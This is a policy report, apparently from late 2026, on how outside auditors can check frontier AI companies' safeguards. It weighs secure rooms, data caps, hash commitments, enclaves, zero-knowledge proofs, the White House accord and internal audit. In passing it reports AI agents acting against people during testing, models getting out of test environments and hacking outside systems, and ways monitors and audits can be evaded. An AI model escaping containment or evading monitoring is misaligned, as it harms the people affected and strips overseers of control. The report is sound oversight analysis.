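The report rates these risks as low, medium or high for each kind of access. Permission to change a model's weights is the most dangerous. Sending prompts and reading the answers is among the safest, but it still carries a medium risk of model theft, because a patient user can collect enough answers to train a similar model, a technique called distillation. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, since companies have published little about real incidents.

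Two leaks show the risk of sharing models with outsiders. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. In January 2024 an employee at a business partner of the French developer Mistral leaked a model that Mistral had shared, according to Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, who proposed borrowing security measures from the nuclear industry. Neither leak came from an auditor, so they are little evidence of how often auditors leak.

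The RUSI report mentions that a model might misbehave on its own but concentrates on people. This gap looks larger now than it did in May. In August, agents that the UK AI Security Institute was testing acted against real people over the internet, and none of the seven risks quite describes that.

The report also says little about how a developer might deceive or spy on its evaluator. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need secrecy as much as developers do, because it is otherwise hard to trust the evaluators' independence or results. For instance, a developer that sees the test questions can train its model to answer them.

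### Who is responsible for what

The RUSI report recommends technical, procedural and contractual controls for most of the risks. The table gives some of them.

| Risk | Technical controls | Procedures and contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Secure enclaves, watermarked outputs, systems that block exports | Session logs, staff screening, a duty to destroy data |
| Capability reconstruction | Access limited to the task | Need-to-know approval, a ban on collecting answers for distillation |
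| Jailbreak | Closed environments for further training | Time-limited testing, agreed rules for disclosing flaws |
| Harmful use | Access tiers based on clearance or the scope of the test | Vetting, a deadline for telling the developer about dangerous abilities, legal protection for good-faith research |
| Accidental exposure | Tools that detect data leaving | Training, a duty to report incidents |
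| Credential compromise | Hardware security keys, minimal permissions | Monitoring, a check of the evaluator's own security before access begins |
| Access persistence | Logins that expire automatically | Regular reviews, a checklist for ending access |

The developer is responsible for every technical control. The developer and evaluator share responsibility for procedural and contractual controls, except that the developer alone approves access and reviews queries to prevent capability reconstruction. The evaluator is not solely responsible for any control. The report recommends no controls for model manipulation, although it rates that risk as high for evaluators who can change the weights.

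It makes sense for the developer to run the technical controls because it owns the systems, but this also gives it power over the audit. With a session log that would expose a thief, the developer can also see which files the auditor opened and what the auditor is starting to suspect. To prevent this, a third party could keep the logs and open them only if somebody suspected a leak. The developer could also use a need-to-know rule to withhold the one document that reveals a weak safeguard.

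Under the controls, publication depends largely on agreements between the evaluators and the developer. Evaluators would have to tell the developer quickly about dangerous capabilities, but the report doesn't specify what should happen if the developer then does nothing.

### How METR protects companies' secrets

METR described its security measures in February 2026. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed", and puts the level at the start of document and chat channel names so staff don't have to remember it. The most restricted information includes facts about unreleased models, such as which company built them and when METR is testing them.

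When a company gives METR access to such a model, METR invents an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use it even when both people in a conversation know which model it refers to. Only the researchers working on that evaluation can run the model or read its answers, and they work in a separate secret copy of METR's code. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses. METR warns in its policy that even saying "we don't have access to that" can reveal information, because a listener can work out the rest by elimination.

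These measures protect companies well against gossip and limit what a single dishonest employee could take. But if only a few people can see the evidence, fewer colleagues can notice a mistake in the analysis. A policy that hides METR's relationships with developers also makes it harder for the public to learn that a company has quietly stopped cooperating.

METR also hired an outside firm, Insight Assurance, to examine its evaluation platform. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* states the firm's opinion that the security controls were suitably designed as of 1 August 2025. The firm did not test whether the controls worked over time or examine the Amazon hosting service on which the platform runs. The examination also came more than a year before Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access. The report is therefore good evidence that METR had a sensible plan in 2025,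 but much weaker evidence of what METR does now.

### Secure rooms and supervised remote access

A secure reading room lets an auditor see everything inside but makes it hard to take anything out. The company puts the material on computers in the room. The auditor hands over his phone and other belongings at the door, then reads the material or runs tests on it. Volkov and colleagues describe the version that intelligence agencies and the aerospace and nuclear industries use, which has soundproof walls, shielding against radio signals, armed guards and regular searches for hidden devices.

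Auditors who inspect material in a reading room can verify only what they see there. They can testify that they read a document describing a monitor, but they can't tell whether the company withheld another document or whether anyone has switched the monitor on. The room also can't stop them from remembering what they read.

Volkov and colleagues think such rooms could easily be cost-effective in cities and universities where many AI researchers work, but they give no cost figures. They also don't know whether working there would reduce an auditor's productivity by 20% or 90%.

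Supervised remote access is cheaper and less strict. The company gives the auditor a locked-down laptop that has no printer connection or USB port and does little except display a session on the company's own computers. Software monitors for unusual behaviour, and the company can lock the laptop remotely. The auditor can still photograph the screen or copy text by hand, which is far too slow for copying a model's weights but quick enough for a short description of how a filter works.

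Both methods let an auditor follow up a suspicion by opening another file, which matters when nobody knows in advance where the problem is. A fixed, automatic test might well have missed the weaknesses that METR's researcher found in Anthropic's agent monitoring.

### Limits on outgoing data

A company can also cap how much data leaves the computers that hold its weights. All traffic has to pass through one gateway, which counts the data and blocks anything above the limit. Suppose the weights take up 1 TB, or 1,000 GB, and the cap is 1 GB a day. Copying everything would take

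1,000 GB ÷ 1 GB per day = 1,000 days.

That is almost three years, which gives the company many chances to notice the theft. The estimate depends on what the thief needs and how many routes he has.

| Change to the example | Time to copy |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 days |
| The thief accepts a compressed version a quarter of the size | 250 days |
| Ten accomplices each have their own 1 GB allowance | 100 days |
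| The cap is 100 MB a day | 10,000 days |
| The thief wants a 1 MB safeguard manual instead of the weights | About 86 seconds |

The last row assumes that data leaves at a steady rate all day. If the gateway allows short bursts, the manual could leak almost at once. A cap therefore protects large secrets but does very little for small ones, such as a list of what a classifier blocks. The company needs a secure room or careful vetting to protect small secrets.

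The cap also fails if somebody can bypass the gateway, for example with a USB stick, so an auditor relying on it should look for other ways to move the weights out as well as checking the setting. The cap also can't prevent distillation, because a thief can build an imitation from the model's answers without copying the weights.

### Hash commitments

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash or work backwards from the hash to an unknown text.

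A cryptographic hash lets a developer commit to a secret document without publishing it. Suppose a developer publishes the hash of its safeguard manual today. A year later, an auditor asks for the manual, computes its hash and compares it with the published one. If they match, the developer has not rewritten the manual since publishing the hash. If the developer changed a rule after an accident to make itself look careful, the hashes will differ.

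A matching hash doesn't show that anybody followed the manual, or that the manual was any good. The developer may also have written several manuals and published a hash for each, planning to later reveal whichever looked best, so the auditor should ask what every published hash refers to. Publishing a hash also doesn't prevent the developer from refusing to hand over the manual.

A published hash can reveal a short secret if outsiders can guess the text. If a company publishes the hash of the sentence "We monitor 40% of agent sessions", an outsider can compute the hash for every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and find the one that matches. To prevent this, the company adds a long random number to the text before computing the hash, and gives the number to the auditor later.

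The method would help with some of the disputes described earlier. If Anthropic had published a hash of the full text of its August risk report, a court or parliament that later obtained that text could confirm that it was the original. Hashing takes almost no effort, so a developer could easily promise to do it.

A company can also commit to a large set of records and later reveal only some of them. It hashes each record, then hashes those hashes together in pairs until one is left, a structure called a Merkle tree. To check a record, the auditor needs only the record and a short chain of hashes, about 20 for a million records. A company could commit to a year of monitoring logs, and the auditor could then choose 300 at random to read. The company couldn't edit embarrassing logs after learning which ones the auditor had picked. It could still have left them out before committing, so the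 auditor needs a separate list of sessions to compare with the logs.

### Secure enclaves and attestation

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that runs code on data even the computer's owner can't read. The processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. Attestation is the processor's signed statement of which software the enclave has loaded.

An enclave can test a secret model on secret questions. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe roughly the following steps:

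1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the software and start it in an enclave, usually on a rented computer.
2. The processor computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads. It signs the hashes with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. Each side checks the signature, compares the hashes with the ones it expects, and makes sure the statement includes a fresh random number, so nobody can reuse an old one.
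4. The developer sends its weights and the evaluator sends its questions through encrypted channels that end inside the enclave.
5. Both sides approve the code for the test. The enclave runs it, sends the results to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

The developer may not want the evaluator to read all of its code. It can black out some passages if the software guarantees that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

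Attestation proves that particular software ran, but not that the software is safe or that the data are genuine. Somebody has to read the software first to check that it is safe. If a developer loads a better-behaved model than the one its engineers use, the enclave will test the wrong model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partial solution. The enclave records the hash of the audited model in a public log, and users later receive signed proof that the model answering them has the same hash. This works for models in enclaves, but a company could still run another model elsewhere.

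The method has improved quickly over three pilots. In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined ran a small trial with Anthropic and the British institute. In place of their secrets, they used GPT-2, which is an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes. Moving the data and running the model took 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

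Schnabl and colleagues, at Cambridge, ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks through a compressed version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in an enclave. This cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary graphics processor. Most of the difference arose because their enclave couldn't use a graphics processor. They expected an enclave that could use one to cost perhaps five times the ordinary price.

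Google's 2026 pilot used an enclave with an Nvidia graphics processor, for which Trask and colleagues cite an overhead below 5%. The pilot was the first to protect both one organisation's proprietary model and another's secret test. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers, taken from a set that had never been exposed to any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model on harmful content specific to Singapore. The evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the questions or the answers (OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*).

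The paper on the pilot shows the public that the method works, but it doesn't report the model's scores or the cost. Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* lists a two-year, $10.9 million grant for developing such tests. NIST has agreed to work with OpenMined on evaluations that could inform voluntary standards.

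An important weakness in the pilot's security was that Google owned the model, ran the cloud and supplied the service that signed and verified the attestation. An enclave is meant to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together to break it. AVERI also couldn't inspect some of Google's code, which Google disclosed and AVERI accepted, and nobody outside Google can rebuild certain parts of the software to check their hashes. The evaluators still had good protection against accidental leaks of their questions, which are a common problem. They were less protected if Google deliberately tried to get the questions, and using another company's cloud would help with that.

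Mistakes in the software can also defeat attestation. The security firm Trail of Bits examined the enclaves that WhatsApp planned to use for AI features and found 28 problems, eight of them severe. Some would have allowed altered code to run while the attestation still looked valid. Meta fixed the serious ones before launch, but Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) warns that other enclaves are likely to repeat such mistakes. Any enclave used in an audit therefore needs to be checked for them too.

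### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. For example, a developer could prove that a particular secret model gave a certain answer without showing the model's weights. The guarantee comes from mathematics, so the auditor doesn't have to trust a chip maker.

The developer first commits to the weights, much as it would commit to a manual. It then rewrites the model's calculation as a very long list of equations. The auditor's software sends random challenges, and the developer's software must give answers that fit both the equations and the commitment. (In practice, a hash function often generates the challenges, so that anyone can check the finished proof later.)

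The challenges save the auditor from redoing the work. Suppose the developer claims that a billion numbers, about 2³⁰, add up to a certain total. A method called sumcheck reduces this claim to 30 short rounds. In each round, the developer sends a simple polynomial and the auditor picks a random point at which to test it. If the polynomials have degree 2 at most and the auditor chooses from about 2⁶¹ possible points, a false total survives with a probability of at most

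30 × 2 / 2⁶¹ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁷.

A neural network consists largely of sums like this one, so the method suits it well.

The proof takes little computation to check but a lot to make. The table shows results for a few systems. The results aren't directly comparable, because the systems prove different things on different hardware.

| System | Model size | What it proves | Time to make | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
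| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters | One run of the model | 388 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | One run of the model | Just under 15 minutes | Seconds or less |
| zkLLMPoT | 1.1–1.5 billion | A claimed result on inputs the auditor chooses | 41–59 seconds | Under half a second |

The first row comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the second from Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, and the third from *zkLLMPoT* (2026). If each test question needed a single run, proofs for 500 questions at 15 minutes each would take about five days on one processor. That delay would be acceptable for an audit but not for a chatbot. *NanoZK* (2026), another system that hides weights from auditors, is also meant for audits and important decisions rather than live conversation.

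The computing overhead is falling quickly. Xia and colleagues also list a system from the company Attestable that handles a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens a second on one processor, which is fast enough for conversation. The largest models are still much bigger.

Some methods need less computation but give up part of the secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a spot check that commits to a whole run in 5.8 milliseconds and then opens only a few of the values, but each check reveals some of the weights. A proof that a calculation is correct isn't automatically zero-knowledge. *Sable* (2026) estimates that about 20,000 of its own faster proofs would reveal a closed model's weights.

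Even a perfect proof covers only the calculation. It can show that a committed filter blocked 98 of 100 test requests, but not that the requests were hard. It also wouldn't have revealed the gap in Anthropic's biological filters for contractors. Questions about what staff do, such as whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts, are hard to express as equations.

### Lessons from arms control

Weapons inspectors have dealt with a similar problem for decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets one member state demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another. The inspected state can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons through "managed access". It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to checking whether banned substances are present, so the inspectors don't learn the recipe for a commercial product.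 It may also let inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. If it refuses full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way.

AI auditors could adopt that last rule. A developer that withheld a document on its monitoring would then have to offer other evidence, such as an interview or a live test. The treaty's record is less encouraging, because no state requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years. An unused right to inspect may still deter cheating, but it gives inspectors little practice.

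Nuclear inspectors need to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning its design. An information barrier is a device that measures the object's radiation, compares the result with agreed limits and shows only a green or red light. The limits might require a minimum mass of plutonium suitable for weapons. The detailed measurements, which could reveal the design, never leave the device. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002. Both hosts and inspectors worried about tampering, since hosts could rig the device to show green and inspectors could hide a recorder in it.

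An enclave could likewise compare an AI company's monitoring logs with its computing bills and report only whether more than 1% of sessions were missing from the logs. The auditor would never see what the engineers were working on.

Even yes-or-no answers can leak a secret if an auditor asks enough questions. Suppose a filter has a secret threshold with a million possible values. An auditor who can ask whether the threshold is above a given number can halve the possibilities each time and find it in 20 questions, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The two sides should therefore agree in advance on the questions and how many there will be, although this makes it harder for the auditor to follow up on an unexpected answer.

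The comparison with weapons fails in two ways. Inspectors can seal a warhead because it is a single object, but software can exist in many copies, so a company could show the auditor a well-guarded model while running another copy without protection. An engineer can also change a setting a minute after the auditor leaves, whereas a chemical plant takes months to rebuild and may leave traces of what it made. Attestation and continuous logging help with both problems, but only on the computers they cover.

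Software is in some respects easier to inspect than warheads. An auditor can use a hash to confirm that two copies of a model are identical bit for bit, which no inspector can do with two warheads. The auditor can also run a destructive test on a copy without damaging the original.

The hardest difference to overcome is that nuclear inspectors can agree on what the green light means, because physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs. Nobody has established how many attacks a monitor must catch, or how many people may safely use an unprotected model, so developers and auditors would have to choose those limits before a device could check them.

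## The White House accord and the auditors companies hire themselves

Six American companies have agreed to set their own standards for safeguards and to hire outside auditors to check them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and that day he also ordered federal agencies to use it. He published the accord, one page of text and one of signatures, on his social network (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

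The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Three of the companies had recently disclosed that their models had got out of test environments. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a poll from that month in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm.

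### The four layers

Each company promised four layers of "controls and audits". webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes them all:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure the models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
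3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It also makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The controls apply during training, so they should cover models that nobody outside the company has seen, which makes the accord broader than a test of a finished product. However, the wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) doesn't mention theft of a model's weights or misuse by staff, two of the main dangers of internal deployment. It refers to "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", so each company can choose whether to include theft and misuse.

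The external auditor's task is also narrow. In Brundage and colleagues' terms, the accord asks for verification of the company's controls but not for an evaluation of whether they are good enough. Suppose a company builds a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions only in English. If it does so reliably, it is operating as intended, and an auditor could pass it even though anyone who asks in French gets an answer. An auditor could do both verification and evaluation if the company agreed.

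### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. Trump had talked of a board of about ten people to oversee it, and by early October he had named four officials to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. It has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

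On 3 December the task force and the six companies met and agreed a timetable. SpaceX took part in place of xAI, which it now owns. The dates come from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company will do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Create a team of its own to monitor the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
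| Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Put minimum standards for those controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

The board meeting is the weakest commitment. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes the companies as "committed" to the January standards but says only that they "will aim" to have the committee meet.

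A company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards for the auditor to apply. It may well ask the auditor to help write those standards, in which case the auditor would be checking its own work. The board committee could also meet as soon as 31 days after the company hires the auditor. Brundage and colleagues expect even the simplest of their four grades of audit to take a few weeks to a few months, so some committees will probably review compliance before they have any outside findings.

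The December statement also blurs the difference between running a safeguard and checking it. In September the companies promised an internal team to make sure the controls worked. The new timetable calls for a team to "monitor model safety", which is itself a control. If the same people monitor the models and check their own monitoring, the company has lost one of its four layers.

Anthropic and OpenAI may already meet the deadline for an external auditor through their autumn agreements with METR and other evaluators. The accord doesn't define "auditor", so it's unclear whether those agreements count.

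### What the accord leaves open

The table compares the companies' promises with the least that a reluctant company could do without clearly breaking them.

| Question | What the companies promised | The least a company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be the auditor? | Somebody external and "independent" | Hire a firm that also sells it other services |
| What does the auditor see? | Nothing specific | Show the auditor written policies but no logs |
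| When does the audit end? | Only a date for hiring the auditor | Let the audit run for years |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing specific | Keep the report secret |
| What follows a bad finding? | The company fixes the problem and the board committee makes sure of it | Dispute that there is a problem |

Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the new controls should monitor, or set a date when the safeguards must be fully in place. A company that misses a deadline faces no clear penalty.

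Publication is the most surprising gap, because the signatories said the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology. If a company publishes nothing, the public has only its word that an audit happened. At a minimum, each company could publish the auditor's name, the scope of the audit, the kind of access the auditor had and the overall conclusion. None of this would help an attacker. Without these details, one company could commission a two-week check of its policies and another a year-long investigation, and both could announce that they had passed an external audit.

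### What internal auditors can see

An internal audit unit checks its own company's controls and reports to the board, not to the managers it checks. The profession dates to the 1930s, and such units are now standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how one might operate at an AI developer. It is the best available guide to what the accord's internal team and board committee could achieve.

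A chief audit executive leads the unit, studies the company's risks and proposes a plan for what to examine over the coming months. The board approves the plan, so managers can't quietly drop an awkward subject from it. The auditors then collect evidence, test the controls and report what they find.

Internal auditors should in principle have unrestricted access to the company's information. They can read policies, control designs and incident records, interview staff, and examine logs and code. They can also repeat their checks. An outside reviewer might see that engineers responded to every monitoring alert during the week of the visit, and an internal auditor could then check whether they did the same in an ordinary week in March and another in July.

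Several reasons for secrecy are much weaker here. A company that fears revealing a new training method to competitors loses little by showing it to an employee who already works under its confidentiality rules, and the material can stay on the company's computers. But a person who can read about every safeguard is an attractive target for thieves and could become an insider threat. Gomez and colleagues discuss limiting these risks with tiers of access, secure rooms, and caps on how long and how much an auditor can read.

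They divide the work into three levels.

| Level | Examples of what auditors check | How fast the findings go out of date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities, reliability of filters | Fast, as new models and jailbreaks appear | High |
| System | Access limits, logging, monitoring, security of weights | At a medium rate | Medium |
| Governance | Who can approve a release, how warnings reach the board | Slowly | Low |

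Most outside testing has been of models, but the safeguards that companies describe least, such as the monitoring of internal agents, are mainly at the system level. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence in 2025 that anyone was checking company-wide controls or whether developers followed their own safety policies. System audits are also cheaper, because computer security auditors already have many of the skills.

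Audit timing is harder to get right. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, or roughly three a year, so an annual audit of one model would miss most of them. More frequent audits would cover more models but take more time from engineers and safety staff. A company could reasonably audit its governance once a year and check its logs continuously.

A company can employ its internal auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two by having a permanent chief work with outside specialists. In the combined arrangement, employees handle the most sensitive material, while the specialists bring expertise and some distance from the company. Gomez and colleagues favour this flexibility, which would suit a developer that can't show an outsider everything.

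### Why reporting lines matter

A company pays its internal auditors, so it matters who sets their salaries and who reads their reports. Suppose an auditor finds that a monitor misses half of the company's agents, and that fixing it would delay a new model by six weeks. If the auditor reports to the executive in charge of the launch, that executive can call the finding minor, ask for more evidence or reassign the auditor, and the board may never hear about the problem.

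If the auditor reports to a board committee, the executive can still argue for the launch, but must persuade people who have read the finding. Even if the committee agrees, someone other than the person responsible for the launch will have made the decision.

Something similar to the first version may have happened at OpenAI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Staff had apparently noticed the danger, so better detection wouldn't have been enough. A direct route to the board might have helped, though nobody can know whether the directors would have acted differently.

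The accord gives the board committee a right to reports from the internal auditors. It doesn't settle whether managers may edit those reports first, or who hires, pays and dismisses the head of the audit team. For the arrangement to work, the committee should probably make those decisions itself and regularly meet the head of the team without executives present.

The internal team's duty to see that problems are "remediated" creates another difficulty, because members who design a repair will later have to judge their own work. It would be safer for the engineers to repair the monitor and the auditors to retest it.

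The committee has its own weaknesses. At Meta, for instance, directors on an independent committee would oversee Zuckerberg, who is both chief executive and chair of the board. Gomez and colleagues note earlier concerns about preserving independence in fast-moving companies led by their founders. Directors also serve the company, so they might know that a safeguard is weak and still accept a risk that falls mostly on other people.

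Nobody outside the company would learn of that decision, because internal auditors normally report in confidence. An external auditor can partly make up for this secrecy by reading the internal reports and checking what happened to each finding. If the internal team reported a serious gap in April and the company closed it in November, the auditor learns a lot about both the safeguard and the board. This also costs less than investigating from scratch.

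### Payment by the audited company

Under the timetable, a company will "hire" its external auditor, which suggests the company will choose and pay the firm that judges it. An auditor who wants another contract next year has a reason to describe a serious problem as a minor one. Financial auditing has the same conflict but has survived with the help of professional standards, regulators and lawsuits. AI audits so far have far less of this protection.

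Choice can be as harmful as payment. The invented audit in the opening example passed 20% of companies with weak safeguards. Suppose a weak company that fails can secretly hire a second auditor, then a third, and announce only a pass. If the auditors make their mistakes independently, its chance of getting at least one pass is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%.

If every silent developer in that example could try three auditors, the probability that one with a pass was weak would double from about 13% to 26%, even though the auditors would be just as good as before. In practice, the auditors would probably share some methods and mistakes, so the effect might be smaller.

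A simple remedy is for companies to name the auditor when they hire it, and to announce and explain any replacement. The board committee could also choose the auditor, so that managers can't reward a lenient one. A stronger remedy would be for all six companies to pay into a fund for audits and for an independent body to assign the auditors. The Frontier Model Forum, which Faisal says now handles contact between the task force and the companies, would be a poor choice to assign them because it is an industry body that represents the companies under audit.

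Refusing payment removes only one source of dependence, since even METR relies on the companies for access. A paid auditor whose contract guarantees access and the right to publish could be more independent in practice than an unpaid one whose access the company can end.

### Scope, past work and politics

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that sells the kind of audits she discusses. She favors minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation, which could bring her firm business and keep out some competitors. But the gaps are real, and Brundage and colleagues also want accreditation for auditors.

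She warns about an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope and then issues a favourable report. For example, a company might ask an auditor to test only the chemical weapons filter in its public chatbot. The auditor could truthfully report that the filter worked very well, but a customer who sees the words "independent audit" might assume that the auditor had also examined the company's internal agents. The report should therefore list, next to its conclusion, the important things the auditor did not examine.

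Desai is also concerned about auditors who helped design the controls they audit. They know the controls well, but they are likely to repeat any mistaken assumption behind the design and would be embarrassed to find a flaw in it. A company could avoid this by using one firm for advice and another for the audit. That may be difficult at first, because few people understand both advanced models and auditing. Desai thinks technical evaluators and professional auditors each have only part of the necessary expertise.

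She also recommends that auditors disclose commercial relationships before they start, explain their methods and let someone independent review the quality of their work. These are sensible precautions, but only a few of them would help when a company disputes a finding. In that case, the auditor needs a contract that lets it take the disagreement to the board committee and, if the finding concerns a serious danger, to someone outside the company.

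Auditors may have to withstand political pressure as well. Basu describes Amodei, the leading advocate of slower development among the signatories, as a "MAGA bogeyman", a hate figure for Trump's supporters. An evaluator whose findings support Amodei's warnings could attract similar attacks. A company that wants good relations with the White House might then prefer a less controversial evaluator. Government testers face pressure too, as the reported halt to CAISI's public reports shows.

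Some of the companies also have political ties to the president. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times. All of this is a reason not to let the task force choose the auditors or decide which findings are published, though none of it is evidence that anyone has interfered with an audit. The concern is greater because no statute limits what the task force may do.

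### The case for starting with voluntary audits

The main advantage of a voluntary system is speed. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety, and Congress is at an impasse. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" earlier proposals from a House task force. The companies, meanwhile, can hire auditors this month. Zuckerberg and Amodei both described the accord as a start, and the signatories accepted that it might later make sense to turn its steps into law.

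Voluntary audits could also improve a later law. Auditors still lack an accepted standard, and six companies trying different auditors and methods would find out what an audit costs, which records are useful and where auditors get stuck. If Congress wrote detailed requirements first, it might commit everyone to tests that turn out to be useless. Companies may also be more open with a reviewer who can't fine them, as they apparently were with METR this year.

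The deadlines, which did not exist before December, have some value even without penalties. From 1 January, journalists, customers and investors can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be a bad sign.

Critics doubt that companies will police themselves when safety conflicts with winning. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks, according to Duball. But Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

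Voluntary audits should catch honest mistakes reasonably well, since most companies want to find them. They are much weaker when the fix is expensive, and they don't cover developers that never signed the accord. The argument about learning also holds only if the companies publish their methods and results. If all six keep them secret, Congress will know little more about auditing in a year than it does now.

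### Federal bills that would go further

The three main proposals in Congress would create a new regulator with legal powers instead of relying on the companies' promises. According to Hashim and colleagues, the regulator would sit in the Commerce Department, and none of the proposals would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | How it differs from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
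| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Places government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

The MONITOR Act would require approval at release, so it would do less about a model that a company never intends to sell. The draft SAFE AI Act is better suited to the problem of undisclosed safeguards, since an evaluator working inside the company can see how it uses its models before any release. Amodei proposed something similar in September, but with private evaluators whom the company would invite, whereas the draft would require the company to admit evaluators.

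The company couldn't replace a government evaluator who found a problem, and the regulator could act on a bad finding. Liability would give executives another reason to take warnings seriously, because a model that broke into somebody else's computers could cost the company money even if nobody intended the break-in. Liability might also make executives reluctant to put warnings in writing, which is one reason to have an evaluator who can inspect the systems directly.

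The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress had passed it in early December 2026, those measures would not have applied until about June 2028, and by then the companies could have released several more generations of models.

Government evaluators would depend on the government instead of the company, which would expose them to the political interference that critics fear at CAISI. Congress could reduce this danger by protecting the evaluators from dismissal and requiring them to publish at least a summary of their findings. The evaluators would still need standards for judging the safeguards, and the companies' own audits could help supply those standards during the 18 months before the law took effect.

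## Confidential filings under California and New York law

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to tell a state agency, in confidence, about dangers from their internal models. New York will do the same from January 2027. Neither law gives the state agency the power to inspect a company's safeguards, so both agencies rely mainly on what companies tell them.

### What California requires

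California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The AGORA database of AI laws contains the full text (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the law's duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

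The law covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

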